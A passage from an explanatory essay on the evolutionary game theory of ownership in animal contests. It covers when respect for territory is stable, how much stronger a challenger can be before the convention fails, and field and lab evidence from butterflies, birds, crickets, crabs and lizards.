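Now let W be an owner's prospects and d the probability that the loser of a fight dies. A floater that wins gains W − W/K, and one that loses gives up d × W/K on average. These are V and C. Respect is stable if V < C, which simplifies to

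K < 1 + d.

Kokko and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the owners' death rate. Since d can't be more than 1, K must be less than 2, so more than half of all floaters must eventually get a territory, even if every fight kills the loser. This is the threshold in the example with 10 offspring, where r had to be more than 5. When fights are less deadly, an even larger share must succeed.

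If K is too high for full respect, the outcome may be partial respect. Owners still always defend, and floaters challenge them in some encounters but not in others. Let f be the floaters' death rate from causes other than fighting, and s the number of territories each one inspects, both over the time it takes an owner to produce one offspring. The stable share of encounters that lead to a challenge is then

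f(K − 1 − d) / (d²s).

If K = 2, d = 0.5, f = 0.5 and s = 10, floaters challenge in 10% of encounters. If d is only 0.1, the formula gives 4.5. A share can't exceed 1, so floaters always challenge.

Partial respect for ownership can be stable because challenges reduce the number of challengers. When floaters fight more, more of them die, and the survivors find vacancies sooner. Waiting then becomes the better choice, and challenges become less common. For owners, however, defense reinforces itself. The more they defend, the fewer floaters survive to challenge them, which makes a territory more valuable and gives owners more reason to defend it.

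The model has four possible stable outcomes in all.

| Outcome | Owners | Floaters | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full respect | Always defend | Never challenge | Owners die often, and fights are dangerous |
| Partial respect | Always defend | Sometimes challenge | Intermediate conditions |
| No respect | Always defend | Always challenge | Owners live long, floaters die quickly and rarely meet new territories, and fights are fairly safe |
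| Reverse rule | Never defend | Always challenge | Owners die often, floaters live long and inspect many territories, and fights are dangerous |

In the model, the reverse rule is stable whenever full or partial respect for ownership is stable. The costs of infinite regress therefore can't be the whole reason the reverse rule is so rare.

### Starting from no respect

The outcome a population reaches depends on where it starts. Kokko and colleagues thought the most plausible ancestral population had no respect for ownership, with animals always fighting over territories. They followed evolution from that state for 1,000 randomly chosen sets of inputs.

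In 592 cases the population ended in full or partial respect, and in 398 it stayed at no respect. It reached the reverse rule in only 10, where the owners' death rate from causes other than fighting was on average 44 times that of the floaters. For a population to move from no respect to the reverse rule, owners have to stop defending while intruders keep attacking, and an owner rarely gains from this unless its territory is worth little to it.

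This is probably the best available explanation of why owners win even when they are no stronger than intruders. But if owners seldom defended their territories to begin with, the population could evolve the reverse rule instead. That starting point may have been uncommon, but the model can't show whether it was.

The figure of 592 also depends on how the random inputs were chosen. The death rates and d were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the number of territories inspected between 0 and 10, which may differ greatly from the distribution in real species. The condition for full respect holds for about 31% of draws from these ranges, so roughly half of the 592 must have ended in partial respect, which includes populations where floaters challenge in most encounters.

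Kokko and colleagues then added differences in strength. In one example without such differences, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters. When half of all animals were born strong and a strong animal always beat a weak one, the share fell to about 23%. The animals in the model know who the owner is but not who is strong. But strong animals win territories more often, so 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters, and a floater that met an owner was likely to lose.

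This effect was fairly small in most of their examples. In one case where floaters always challenged owners of equal strength, the largest possible advantage for strong animals only reduced the share of challenges to 78%. The authors infer that strength reinforces respect for ownership but is not needed to produce it. In their 2023 review, however, Leimar and McNamara still thought that owners tend to win mainly because they fight better or value the territory more.

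Morris and MacEachern (2013), in *Respect for property rights*, simulated animals that challenge others for good territories alongside animals that only look for unoccupied space. The two types often coexisted, and the peaceful ones did better overall, especially when defence was demanding. However, the peaceful type also gives up its own territory when challenged, so it is closer to Dove than to bourgeois.

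### What remains of the objection

The model confirms Grafen's argument for the conditions he had in mind. If owners live long and floaters die quickly without finding many territories, floaters have little to lose and always challenge. Between these conditions and the ones that allow full respect, the model predicts partial respect instead of the constant fighting he predicted. Grafen had also asked why an intruder would approach an owner at all if it always retreats, and under partial respect the reason is that it sometimes wins. But some animals still die in fights, and many territories change hands by force, so the convention does not do what Maynard Smith and Parker hoped it would.

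The model also leaves out the animals that worried him most, those that expect to lose for the rest of their lives. Every floater in the model has the same chance of finding a vacancy, and none knows whether it is strong or weak. A small adult that knew it would always be small would have worse prospects than the average floater, and it might attack where the average floater would wait. People or AI systems that the law barred from owning anything could be in a similar position.

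Unequal holdings may undermine the convention too. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) models two equally strong parties that hold different amounts of a resource. A strategy called Restraint With Retaliation, which respects the other's possessions unless attacked, is stable when the ratio between the two holdings is fairly low, but not when one party has far more than the other.

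## How much stronger a challenger can be before the convention fails

Most of the models so far assume that owner and intruder are equally likely to win a fight. Ownership can also settle a contest when the owner is weaker, but only up to a certain difference in strength. The limit depends mainly on how much the intruder would lose if its attack failed.

### The threshold

Suppose the intruder wins a fight with probability x, where x is more than one half, and owners always defend. An intruder that leaves gets 0. One that attacks gains V with probability x and otherwise loses C, so on average it gets xV − (1 − x)C. It does better to respect ownership only if

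xV < (1 − x)C, which is the same as C/V > x/(1 − x).

The owner's part of the rule puts no further limit on x, because any owner prepared to fight, however weak, keeps the whole prize as long as intruders leave. Maynard Smith and Parker derived this inequality as the condition for a paradoxical strategy, a stable rule by which the weaker side wins, and called the result unforeseen.

| Intruder's chance of winning (x) | C/V must be more than | C needed when V = 4 |
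|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 396 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 3,996 |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value |

With V = 4 and C = 12, the convention holds only when x is below 0.75. At x = 0.7 an attack is worth −0.8 to the intruder, and at x = 0.8 it is worth +0.8.

The loss C needed to deter an intruder rises steeply with its chance of winning, because a stronger intruder suffers that loss less often. An intruder that wins 99% of its fights loses a tenth as often as one that wins 90%, so defeat must be about ten times as harmful to deter it. An intruder that always wins never incurs C, so no value of C can deter it.

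Greater strength may also reduce C, because a party that heals quickly or can replace what it loses has less to fear from defeat. If C fell from 12 to 4 in the example, the convention would fail as soon as the intruder had any advantage.

The V and C in this condition are the intruder's own. In *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, Matsumura and Kobayashi let the two sides differ in how much they value the prize and how much they lose if injured. The owner's value and loss don't affect whether the intruder should leave an owner that is certain to fight. An owner that values its territory ten times as much as the intruder does may be more willing to fight, but this doesn't raise the threshold.

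Grafen's way of calculating C makes the condition even harder to meet. In the earlier example, an owner could expect 10 offspring, and an evenly matched intruder should wait only if it could expect more than 5. An intruder that wins with probability x should wait only if it could expect more than 10x. At x = 0.9 the threshold is 9, almost as many as an owner could expect.

### Why the stronger side usually wins

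Now consider the opposite rule, by which the weaker side gives way whether or not it is the owner. Breaking this rule gets the weaker side (1 − x)V − xC on average, so the rule is stable if

C/V > (1 − x)/x.

Strength can settle a contest if C is at least a third of V at x = 0.75, or a ninth of V at x = 0.9. When the challenger is strong, there is a wide range of payoffs in which strength can settle a contest but a weaker owner's claim cannot. At x = 0.9, that range runs from C/V = 1/9 to C/V = 9. Below it both sides fight, and above it a rule based on either strength or ownership is stable.

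Even where both rules are stable, a population is more likely to arrive at the one that favours the stronger side. With V = 4, C = 12 and x = 0.7, the stronger side does better to fight unless the weaker side fights more than 71% of the time, while the weaker side does better to fight only if the stronger side fights less than 22% of the time.

Suppose the population starts at the mixed equilibrium, where everyone ignores strength and fights in a third of contests. The stronger side then gains by fighting more often and the weaker side by fighting less often. Each change makes the other more beneficial, until the stronger side always wins. Under the reverse rule, the weaker side wins, but neither side would gain by following it until most weak animals were fighting and most strong ones were holding back. When the two sides are equally strong, the threshold is one third of each side fighting,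 which is where the population starts, so neither rule is favored.

Maynard Smith and Parker proved something similar for a war of attrition in which one side has more to gain. A population that ignores this difference can evolve a rule by which the side with more to gain stays, but not a rule by which it leaves. They concluded that paradoxical strategies like the second are unlikely in nature, though they could not rule them out.

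This argument is weaker against an ownership convention that already exists, because the convention could become established among evenly matched animals and then continue to work when a somewhat stronger intruder appears. The outcome depends on the starting point, as it did in the model of Kokko and colleagues.

### Would a weaker owner really fight?

The owner has so far been assumed to always defend. But once attacked, an owner can only give way and get 0, or fight. With V = 4 and C = 12, even an equally matched owner gets −4 on average from fighting, and one that wins 30% of its fights gets 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 12 = −7.2. An intruder that expects the owner to act on these payoffs will attack, and the owner will leave.

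If both sides have the same V and C, this problem arises whenever the convention works. A stronger intruder stays away only if C/V is greater than x/(1 − x), which is more than 1. An attacked owner gains by fighting back only if C/V is less than (1 − x)/x, which is less than 1, so no value of C/V satisfies both conditions. If the possible injury is serious enough to keep the intruder away, it is also serious enough to make the owner give up if attacked.

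Game theorists say that such a threat isn't credible. The bourgeois rule is still a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, which would require each party's plan to be the best choice at every point the contest might reach. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) discusses the extreme case in which one class of animals threatens never to concede and the other always leaves at once. This threat fails for the same reason. The strategy isn't an ESS either, because an animal that would give up after a while does just as well against opponents that always leave at once.

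An evolved animal doesn't work out its best move afresh each time, so it may fight even when that is a mistake. Parker and Rubenstein used the war of attrition to study whether natural selection would preserve this tendency. In that model, an animal's willingness to stay, which they call its "reserve strategy", can drift because contests normally don't reveal it.

They then allowed rare individuals to break the convention, either through mutation or because they mistook their role. These encounters expose the reserve strategy to selection. If the difference between the sides affects strength or payoff, selection adjusts the reserve strategy until only the common-sense rule is stable, and the weaker side, or the side that values the prize less, gives way. Occasional tests therefore remove a weaker owner's determination to defend what it holds.

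When the parties differ in both strength and the value they place on the prize, Parker and Rubenstein's rule is that the one with the lower V/K should leave. V is the value a party places on the prize and K is the rate at which it suffers losses during the contest, so V/K is how long it could continue before its losses equalled the value of the prize. If an owner values a territory at 10 and loses 2 a minute, its V/K is 5 minutes. A stronger intruder that values the territory at only 6 but loses 1 a minute has a V/K of 6 minutes, so the owner should leave. An owner that values the territory more can hold out against a stronger intruder if the difference in value outweighs the difference in their rates of loss.

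The same is true in the Hawk-Dove game. A weaker owner's defence is credible if the owner gains by fighting, which requires its C/V to be less than (1 − x)/x. At x = 0.7, an owner that would lose 12 in a defeat must value the resource at more than 28. This defence deters the intruder only if the intruder's C/V is more than x/(1 − x). At x = 0.9, the intruder's C/V must be above 9 and the owner's below 1/9, so the intruder's must be more than 81 times the owner's. That could happen if the owner had no other way to live and the intruder had many. The desperado effect would then favour the owner.

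A commitment to fight can also last if intruders can see it. Suppose intruders attack every owner that would give way, but only a fraction m of them attack a visibly committed owner. With V = 4, C = 12 and x = 0.7, a committed owner gets 4 when left alone and −7.2 when attacked, so it does better than an owner that always gives way as long as m is below about 36%. If intruders can't see the commitment, a committed owner still gets −7.2 when attacked, but does no better than a bluffing owner when left alone.

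Likewise, a commitment built into a device or an artificial agent deters only those who know about it and believe that nobody will switch it off. No commitment helps once x is above the threshold, because the intruder then gains on average by attacking even an owner that is certain to fight.

A little irrationality doesn't necessarily protect owners. Nalebuff and Riley considered a war of attrition in which each animal has a small probability of never giving in once a conflict has started. Without such animals, their model has a range of equilibria, including some in which a visible but irrelevant difference decides almost every contest. With them, it has only one. If the two classes of animal value the prize alike, both classes behave alike in that equilibrium, and the visible difference has no effect. An intruder might face an owner that will never give in, but an owner might also face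 such an intruder, so the possibility doesn't favour ownership.

### Costs the loser can impose

The threshold also assumes that an intruder that wins a fight comes away with the whole of V. A weaker owner may be able to hurt the winner or damage the prize before it loses. Let k be the cost it imposes in this way. The winner's gain is then V − k, and the intruder does better to leave if

x(V − k) < (1 − x)C, or k > V − C(1 − x)/x.

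With V = 4 and C = 12, the threshold for x rises from 0.75 to 0.8 when k is 1, to about 0.86 when k is 2, and to about 0.92 when k is 3.

| Intruder's chance of winning (x) | k needed when V = 4 and C = 12 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | more than 0 |
| 0.8 | more than 1 |
| 0.9 | more than 2.67 |
| 0.99 | more than 3.88 |
| 1 | more than 4 |

The intruder suffers C only when it loses and k when it wins, and a much stronger intruder nearly always wins. The k needed to deter it therefore never exceeds V, while the C needed grows without limit as the intruder gets stronger. A weak owner facing a much stronger intruder should therefore put its effort into making victory unprofitable, which can work even if the owner has no chance of winning.

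How hard it is for an owner to deter a stronger intruder depends on how much the intruder values the prize. Spoiling a small prize may be enough, but the owner of something very valuable would have to do the intruder a great deal of harm, which a strong intruder may be able to prevent.

An owner that has to choose to inflict k faces the same credibility problem as before. If destroying its own property or prolonging a hopeless fight makes the owner worse off, it will be tempted to give way. This problem doesn't arise if the taking triggers the loss automatically, as when a safe destroys its contents if someone forces it open. The thief then gets V − k even if the owner has run away, and so has nothing to gain when k is greater than V. If k is less than V, the owner's readiness to fight must still provide the rest of the deterrence.

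An intruder also has less reason to attack if peace gives it something. Matsumura and Kobayashi include a strategy, Retaliator, that shares the prize but fights back when attacked. Against a Retaliator, the stronger side gets V/2 without a fight, so it attacks only if xV − (1 − x)C is more than V/2. With V = 4 and C = 12, sharing is stable until x reaches 0.875, compared with 0.75 for a rule that gives the owner everything. At x = 0.9, sharing is stable if C is more than 4 times V, while the owner rule requires C to be more than 9 times V.

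But sharing is fragile. If enough strong animals start to attack, the weaker side does better by giving way than by retaliating, and the population changes to the rule that the stronger wins. Sharing also doesn't deter an intruder that is certain to win, since that intruder can take the other half as well.

### When size and ownership point opposite ways

Real contestants can usually see more than one difference between them. In *The role of asymmetries in animal contests*, a 1979 working paper published as an article in 1981, Peter Hammerstein analysed contests in which the parties differ in both size and ownership. In his model, the larger side is more likely to win, ownership has no effect on payoffs, and both sides know who is larger and who is the owner. He argued that when size and ownership favour opposite sides, one or the other should settle the contest.

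Both contestants know which of them is larger and which is the owner, so a population can have a separate rule for each kind of meeting. If the owner is larger, size and ownership both favour it. If the two are the same size, ownership can decide. When a small owner meets a large intruder, either size or ownership can decide the contest if C/V is above x/(1 − x), but only size can if C/V is below it. With V = 4 and C = 12, one stable rule is that owners win unless the intruder would win at least three fights out of four.

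A population could also stop respecting ownership at a smaller advantage, for instance when the intruder would win 60% of fights. An owner there would expect an intruder with a 70% chance of winning to attack, and would leave, so an intruder that held back would give up a prize it could have taken without a fight. Payoffs limit how strong a challenger can be before the convention fails, but the cut-off within that limit is itself a convention.

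Matsumura and Kobayashi, who extended Hammerstein's model to animals that live in groups, describe what happens when a dominant animal grows old. Suppose its chance of beating a rival falls from 80% to 40%. The rival is now the stronger of the two, but with V = 4 and C = 12 an attack is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 12 = −2.4 to it, so it still does better to give way. The old animal keeps its priority until its chance of winning falls below 25%. The rival then gains by attacking and becomes dominant.

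Deference of this kind can therefore last for a time after a change in strength. An observer might wrongly conclude that the convention would restrain any challenger, when this one is not yet strong enough to attack. The intruder defers at both x = 0.55 and x = 0.74, but attacks at x = 0.76.

### Errors in judging strength

So far, both sides have known exactly how strong they are. In the Maynard Smith and Parker model described earlier, animals sometimes misjudge an opponent's size. Large and small animals are equally common, and each judgement is right two times out of three. No animal mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one, or a smaller one for a larger one.

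If large animals always beat small ones, no rule that favours the smaller side is stable at any C/V. If large animals win only two fights out of three, such a rule is stable when C/V is between about 2.3 and 18. If animals judged size perfectly, the lower limit would be 2 and there would be no upper limit. Errors make the rule unstable when fights are extremely harmful, because two animals of the same size sometimes each judge the other to be larger, and both fight. The rule that the larger side wins has the same upper limit.

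Other kinds of ignorance can protect a weak owner. Suppose intruders have a 90% chance of winning a fight in three contests out of ten and a 10% chance in the other seven, and can't tell which kind of contest they are in. With V = 4 and C = 12, attacking loses them 6.56 on average, so they should always leave. An intruder that recognised the favourable contests would gain 2.4 on average by attacking in each one. Parker and Rubenstein similarly conclude that if owners usually have the advantage, an "owner wins" convention can persist because intruders can't tell when breaking it would benefit them. The convention holds only while the two sides are fairly similar. Intruders that judged strength better would find the exceptions, and Parker and Rubenstein also calculated that selection for better assessment becomes stronger as assessment improves.

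A weak owner can also try to look strong, which protects it best where fights are most harmful. Maynard Smith and Parker considered an animal that appears one size larger than it is but behaves according to its real size. When C is greater than V, such a bluffer always spreads through an honest population if opponents can't detect the bluff, because it never gets into a serious fight. Animals that can detect the bluff then spread if C/V is less than 2, assuming that a difference in bluff hides a real difference in size as often as it makes equal animals look unequal. When injury is more serious than that, detecting bluff can be a disadvantage, because it leads an animal to fight equals when appearances would have settled the contest.

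Animals can also discover who is stronger by starting to fight. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled this as a series of rounds, like two rams butting heads. The prize is worth 10, and losing each of the first five rounds reduces an animal's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. Each animal knows how unequal the contest is but not which of them is stronger. If the stronger animal wins between 70% and 80% of rounds, the stable strategy is to retreat after losing the third round. At 85% or 90% it is to retreat after losing the second, and at 95% or more after losing the first. A much stronger challenger can therefore expose a weak owner in one round, with little at stake, and the owner does best to leave when it loses.

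### Repeated dealings and other parties

Maynard Smith and Parker's model treats each contest as a single meeting between strangers, although they thought that territorial neighbours and members of a dominance hierarchy probably remember earlier encounters. If opponents meet repeatedly, a defence that is not worthwhile in a single contest may become so. In the example with x = 0.7, an owner that fights gets 7.2 less than one that gives way. If fighting once persuaded the intruder to leave it alone on two later occasions, each worth 4, the owner would more than recover the difference. But the intruder may also accept harm in a first fight in order to win every later contest unopposed. When the intruder is much stronger, that first fight does it little harm and harms the owner badly.

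The model also has no third parties. In a group, several weak parties can defend together, which lowers x, and others can punish a taker, which adds to its losses whether or not it wins. Outside help can also be mistaken for a convention between two animals. For example, female macaques seem to follow a rule that a younger sister outranks an older one. Matsumura and Kobayashi explain how a convention between the sisters could maintain that order, but their mother's support could have the same effect.

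The basic game also gives both sides the same two choices. Maynard Smith's classification of animal contests includes a separate type in which the two roles have different options, as parents and offspring do. A much stronger party may have extra options, such as taking the thing unseen or weakening the owner before any contest begins. The threshold x/(1 − x) applies only to open attack. An intruder that reliably avoids detection escapes both C and k, so V alone is enough reason to take the thing.

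## Evidence from animals on residency and fighting ability

Owners win most of the contests that biologists observe, which is consistent with every theory so far. An owner may hold its territory because it is strong, or fight harder because it knows what the territory is worth. To find out whether ownership itself settles contests, researchers have to keep the same animals, change which one is the owner, and see whether the winner changes.

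### Swapping the owner

The best-known experiment of this kind is Davies's, on speckled wood butterflies, although he hadn't planned to test a theory. He had just finished a doctorate on pied wagtails, and had noticed that an owner feeding elsewhere kept returning to its territory to chase off visitors. He suspected that a newcomer left in peace would learn its way around, come to value the place and become harder to evict. He spent a winter trying and failing to catch wagtails to test this. Speckled woods were much easier to catch, and between 25 July and 30 August 1976 he marked several hundred of them, using a felt-tip pen through the net to put coloured spots on their wings.

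Davies told Sridhar that he expected the butterflies to behave as he thought the wagtails would. He removed an owner, waited for another male to settle in the sunspot and then released the first one. The newcomer won every time, even if he had held the sunspot for only a minute or two and the original owner had held it for hours.

Davies worried that time in the net might have weakened the males he removed, so he released some of them onto empty sunspots, where they all quickly took up residence again. This shows that they could still fly and settle, but not that they could still win a contest, because they faced no rivals.

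Davies also tried to create two owners of one sunspot by slipping a second male in unnoticed. He succeeded only five times, because the owner usually spotted the second male and drove it off. When the two males met, they fought far more intensely than in the usual contest, which was a few seconds of spiralling. In his excitement, Davies let the butterflies go without recording which one returned to the sunspot.

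The bourgeois rule predicts both results, since the winner should change when the roles do, and two animals that each regard themselves as the owner should fight. Gilbert's swallowtails also fought after sharing a hilltop, though that experiment involved only one pair.

Kummer's role reversal with hamadryas baboons avoids one weakness of Davies's butterfly experiment, in which the losers had just come out of a net. The baboon who held back had been watching the other male with the female. But the pair's fifteen minutes together may have changed the female as well as the males' roles. If she had accepted the first male and would resist another, the second male had a practical reason to stay away.

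In 1985 Sigg and Falett extended the work on baboons from females to objects. The baboons behaved as though an object belonged to whichever animal possessed it, and some first possessors met no challenge. Female choice doesn't explain this result, because an object has no preference for its holder. However, holding an object also makes it easier to keep.

Swapping the roles of owner and intruder rules out explanations based on permanent differences between the two animals, but not those based on advantages of holding the resource, because these advantages pass to the new owner.

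### What an owner gains by staying

In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs (1982) ran the experiment on great tits that Davies had hoped to run on wagtails. He took resident pairs off their territories for short periods, let other pairs move in and then released the original owners. The two pairs' fights were longer and more physical than those that usually occurred between neighbours or between owners and ordinary intruders. The longer the replacements had been there, the more often they won. The intensity of the contests first rose and then fell as the replacements' time on the territory increased.

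If great tits followed an arbitrary rule that the current occupant wins, a pair that had held a territory for an hour should do as well as one that had held it for days. The gradual increase in the newcomers' success fits better with a territory whose value grows as the birds learn it. That could also explain the peak in escalation, because the two pairs would fight hardest when they had about equally much at stake. But a convention could also produce fights while both pairs still regarded themselves as owners, so the rise in the newcomers' success is stronger evidence than the escalation.

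Davies thought butterflies might differ from birds here because the sunspots they defend move. The male he followed on his first day travelled 20 or 30 metres across the woodland floor as its patch of light shifted. An owner can't learn the features of a place that keeps changing, so Davies suggested that speckled woods might settle contests by who was there first instead.

However, an owner can become more willing to fight within minutes, without learning the terrain. Male field crickets use burrows to hide from predators and attract females, and they defend them fiercely. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* reviews laboratory work in which previously submissive males became highly aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter, and often beat an aggressive intruder. The effect first became significant after two minutes and was strongest after fifteen. It declined fifteen minutes after the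 researchers removed the shelter. Shelters made of wire or with a transparent roof had less effect, and darkness alone had none.

The reversal took Davies's newcomers about two minutes, and he read that speed as a sign of a simple rule about who was there first. But the crickets show that a brief stay can also make an animal prepared to fight harder, so an intruder may leave because the owner is more determined.

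### Testing the butterflies again

Other researchers did not get the same result from the swap. For *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed contests in Sweden at 24 frames a second. They saw 17 cases in which an owner left its sunspot for a few minutes without being netted, a newcomer landed there, and the owner came back and regained it. Being in the sunspot when the owner returned did not settle these contests.

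Their films also showed that contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, but only 10 seconds after a week of activity. Wickman and Wiklund suggested that sunspots matter most as places to meet females when the air is cold, so owning one becomes less important as the season warms up. Davies had worked in late July and August of an exceptionally sunny summer, when most males got a sunspot sooner or later. He now thinks his intruders left quickly because a sunspot that would soon fall vacant wasn't worth a big fight. That explains the short contests, but not why the original owner lost in Oxford and won in Sweden.

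One possible reason is temperature. In 1998 Stutt and Willmer asked whether the hottest males always win, since a male basking in a sunspot warms up and may then fly better. Davies's males could have cooled down in the net while the newcomers warmed up in the sun. Davies had not considered temperature because the males in the canopy were also in sunshine. But Van Dyck and Matthysen, in *Thermoregulatory differences between phenotypes in the speckled wood butterfly*, found that darker males, which are more likely to patrol for females than to hold a sunspot, had lower body temperatures on average than paler ones. It was therefore at least plausible that owners and intruders differed in warmth.

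Kemp and Wiklund tested the idea in controlled conditions, ruled out temperature, and concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. In their account, some males are naturally more aggressive, so they win more contests and accumulate in the sunspots. An intruder therefore usually faces an owner that has won before.

This would explain why the original owners regained their sunspots in Wickman and Wiklund's study, since they would have been the more aggressive males. It doesn't explain Davies's swaps, in which the original owner always lost. Those results remain odd unless netting harmed the males more than his control showed.

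Later work on speckled woods also points to behaviour rather than size. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, Kaiser and colleagues (2019) tested males that had never been in a territorial contest. More active males were more likely to win, while age, body form and boldness had little effect. If activity helps a male win his first sunspot, the owners found in the field will tend to be the more active males.

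Motivation also affects who wins. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage, in which males that had recently encountered females near a territory persisted longer and won more often. Males have good reason to fight for a territory. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let virgin females in a large enclosure with one sunspot choose between the sunspot's owner and a male without a territory. Owners mated about twice as often, mainly because they noticed females flying through the light.

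It isn't certain that these encounters between male butterflies are contests. The males circle and chase each other without apparent physical attack, and an owner takes off towards a male visitor much as he would towards a female. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* (2016) reviews whether the chases are aggressive displays or courtship. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* (2026) proposes that a male chases another for longer the more attractive he finds him as a possible mate, and that the one that gives up first appears to lose.

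The proposal draws on a result from Kaiser and colleagues, who marked their butterflies with coloured dots to tell them apart. Males with a red dot won more often than males with a green one. If red made a male less attractive, his opponent would have stopped chasing him sooner and he would seem to have won. In black swallowtails, males that researchers had altered to look like females lost more contests, and the aerial chases lasted longer. Davies also marked his butterflies with several colours and later regretted not checking whether the colours made a difference.

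If the chases are courtship, V and C have little effect on when they end, and the butterflies provide no evidence about respect for property. But we would still need to explain why the male that held the sunspot before the chase is so often the one that returns to it.

### Larger intruders and smaller owners

The butterflies that Davies and his successors studied differ little in strength. A clearly larger intruder is a harder test of ownership. Hammerstein's model, described in the previous section, allows a rule by which owners win unless the intruder is much stronger, and he and Riechert later studied the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta* in the field. Weight matters a great deal in this species, as the experiments with lead weights showed. In their review, Kokko and colleagues report that owners in Hammerstein and Riechert's 1988 study won only when the difference in size was small.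 The study compared two local forms of the spider, whose behaviour differed in line with differences in the payoffs.

The same pattern appears in 14 of the roughly one hundred entries in Kokko and colleagues' table, including those for hermit crabs, sand-bubbler crabs, sticklebacks, wall lizards and red squirrels. We would expect this if ownership were a convention that fails once the intruder's chance of winning is high enough. We would also expect it if ownership gave a small real advantage, such as a firmer foothold, that a larger opponent could overcome.

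Residency effects in fiddler crabs, which defend burrows, can have different causes. In *Uca annulipes*, holding the burrow makes the owner a better fighter, while in *Uca pugilator*, stronger crabs tend to become owners. In *Uca vocans*, fighting ability affected the outcome but ownership did not. If we saw only that owners usually won, we couldn't tell the first two species apart, and neither would be following a convention.

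Results can differ within one species as well. In sand gobies, a small fish whose males defend nests, ownership had an effect of its own in staged contests but not in a field experiment. When convict cichlids fought as pairs over breeding sites, owners won only if the size difference was small, while a study of single fish found no effect of ownership. These differences may come from the set-up, the stage of breeding or what the owner had to defend, so a result from one experiment is weak evidence about a whole species.

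Some weaker owners beat stronger intruders. In staged contests between male tawny dragons, an Australian lizard, *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports that smaller residents were more likely to win than larger intruders. When neither lizard was a resident, the larger male won more often. The researchers controlled for body temperature and diet, and their design ruled out that the residents were better fighters to begin with. But the contests often escalated to wrestling, which shouldn't happen if the intruders were following the bourgeois rule. The residents may have won because they knew the ground better or had more to lose.

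Owners of the dragonfly *Macrothemis imitans* won all their disputes, according to *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans*, and none of the bodily traits that the researchers measured predicted which males held territories. These results seem to support an ownership convention, but the males sometimes collided in flight, so their contests may have carried a risk of injury. The researchers also removed the owners soon after the day's activity began, perhaps before enough fights had taken place for the better fighters to win territories. Owners may also have differed from other males in a trait that the researchers didn't measure. In speckled wood butterflies, researchers learned little from body size and found a difference only when they measured behaviour.

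### Ownership compared with strength

Kokko and colleagues conclude that most studies testing residency against fighting ability find that fighting ability has the stronger influence on who wins. A simple count of the entries in their table doesn't show this, because about sixty record an effect of both, about twenty an effect of ownership alone and about twenty an effect of fighting ability alone. The count treats a slight advantage for owners the same as an overwhelming advantage for the larger animal, and it doesn't show which factor prevails when they conflict. In 14 entries, for example, both had an effect, but owners won only against opponents of similar size, so size prevailed when the two conflicted.

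Most studies in the table used body size as a proxy for fighting ability, so an entry showing no effect of fighting ability may mean only that size was a poor measure of it.

Kokko and colleagues found that strong residency effects turned up most often in three situations.

| Situation | Examples | How owners benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The contestants are about the same size | Funnel-web spiders, red squirrels, wall lizards | Neither side has much advantage in strength, so ownership can decide |
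| Stronger animals accumulate as owners | Sand gobies, tarantula hawk wasps, red-shouldered widowbirds | Intruders usually face a better fighter |
| Holding the resource makes the owner stronger | Crayfish and fiddler crabs in burrows | The owner has a better position |

An ownership convention has much effect only when contestants are about the same size. Otherwise, the intruder usually faces a stronger opponent and would do well to leave even if no animal respected ownership. Even between animals of equal size, the owner may value the resource more, as seems to be true of great tits.

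A few of the studies concern contests between different species. In a study of contests over shelters in Japan, native crayfish that owned a shelter kept it against the introduced signal crayfish only when the difference in size was small. In a study of two salamander species from different genera, ownership affected the outcome for both species, and fighting ability did not. Two studies are too few to tell whether ownership is generally less secure against another species. But an introduced species such as the signal crayfish may not share the history that produced the native species' habits.

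### Contests that nobody records

All of these comparisons depend on what researchers count as a contest. If a convention works perfectly, an intruder sees the owner and leaves, and an observer may record nothing. In 1994 Turner studied fighting tactics in male Mozambique mouthbrooders, a cichlid fish, and left out the 95% of cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

Analysing only fights can understate how often owners keep their territory. Suppose, as an invented example, that intruders meet owners 1,000 times and leave without a fight in 950 cases. Owners win 30 of the other 50 encounters, which are fights. Their success rate is 60% if we count only the fights, but 98% if we include the retreats.

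But Grafen pointed out that some of the animals that left may never have wanted the territory, and may have been passing through or looking for an empty one. If nine in ten of the 950 were not challengers, only 95 retreats show respect for the owner, and the owners' success rate is 125 out of 145, or about 86%. If none of them were challengers, it is 60% again. The same observations fit both strong respect for ownership and none, depending on what the intruders were after.

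Owners can win most contests even when no intruder respects ownership. Intruders with little to lose may attack whenever they meet an owner, even though they will probably be beaten. An observer who recorded only the winners would then report a strong residency effect.

Kokko and colleagues think Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies may be a case of this. The males in that experiment always started contests at once, which suggests intruders were quite willing to fight. If the more aggressive males have accumulated as owners, they will usually win even when challenged. This corresponds to the outcome of the earlier model in which floaters always challenge, with differences in strength added.

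To measure respect for ownership properly, researchers need to know how willing an intruder is to fight as well as how likely it is to win. Owners of two crayfish species start most conflicts, even when smaller than the intruder, and freshwater angelfish attack more often as owners than as intruders, whatever their size. In these cases, ownership affects behaviour before strength can. Researchers can also set an animal against an opponent it can't beat, as Kemp did with butterflies in 2002, so that its persistence can't reflect its success.

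Kokko and colleagues also recommend staging contests between animals with a wide range of differences in strength and fitting a curve to the results. The usual choice is a logistic regression, which gives the chance that the intruder wins as

1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS)),

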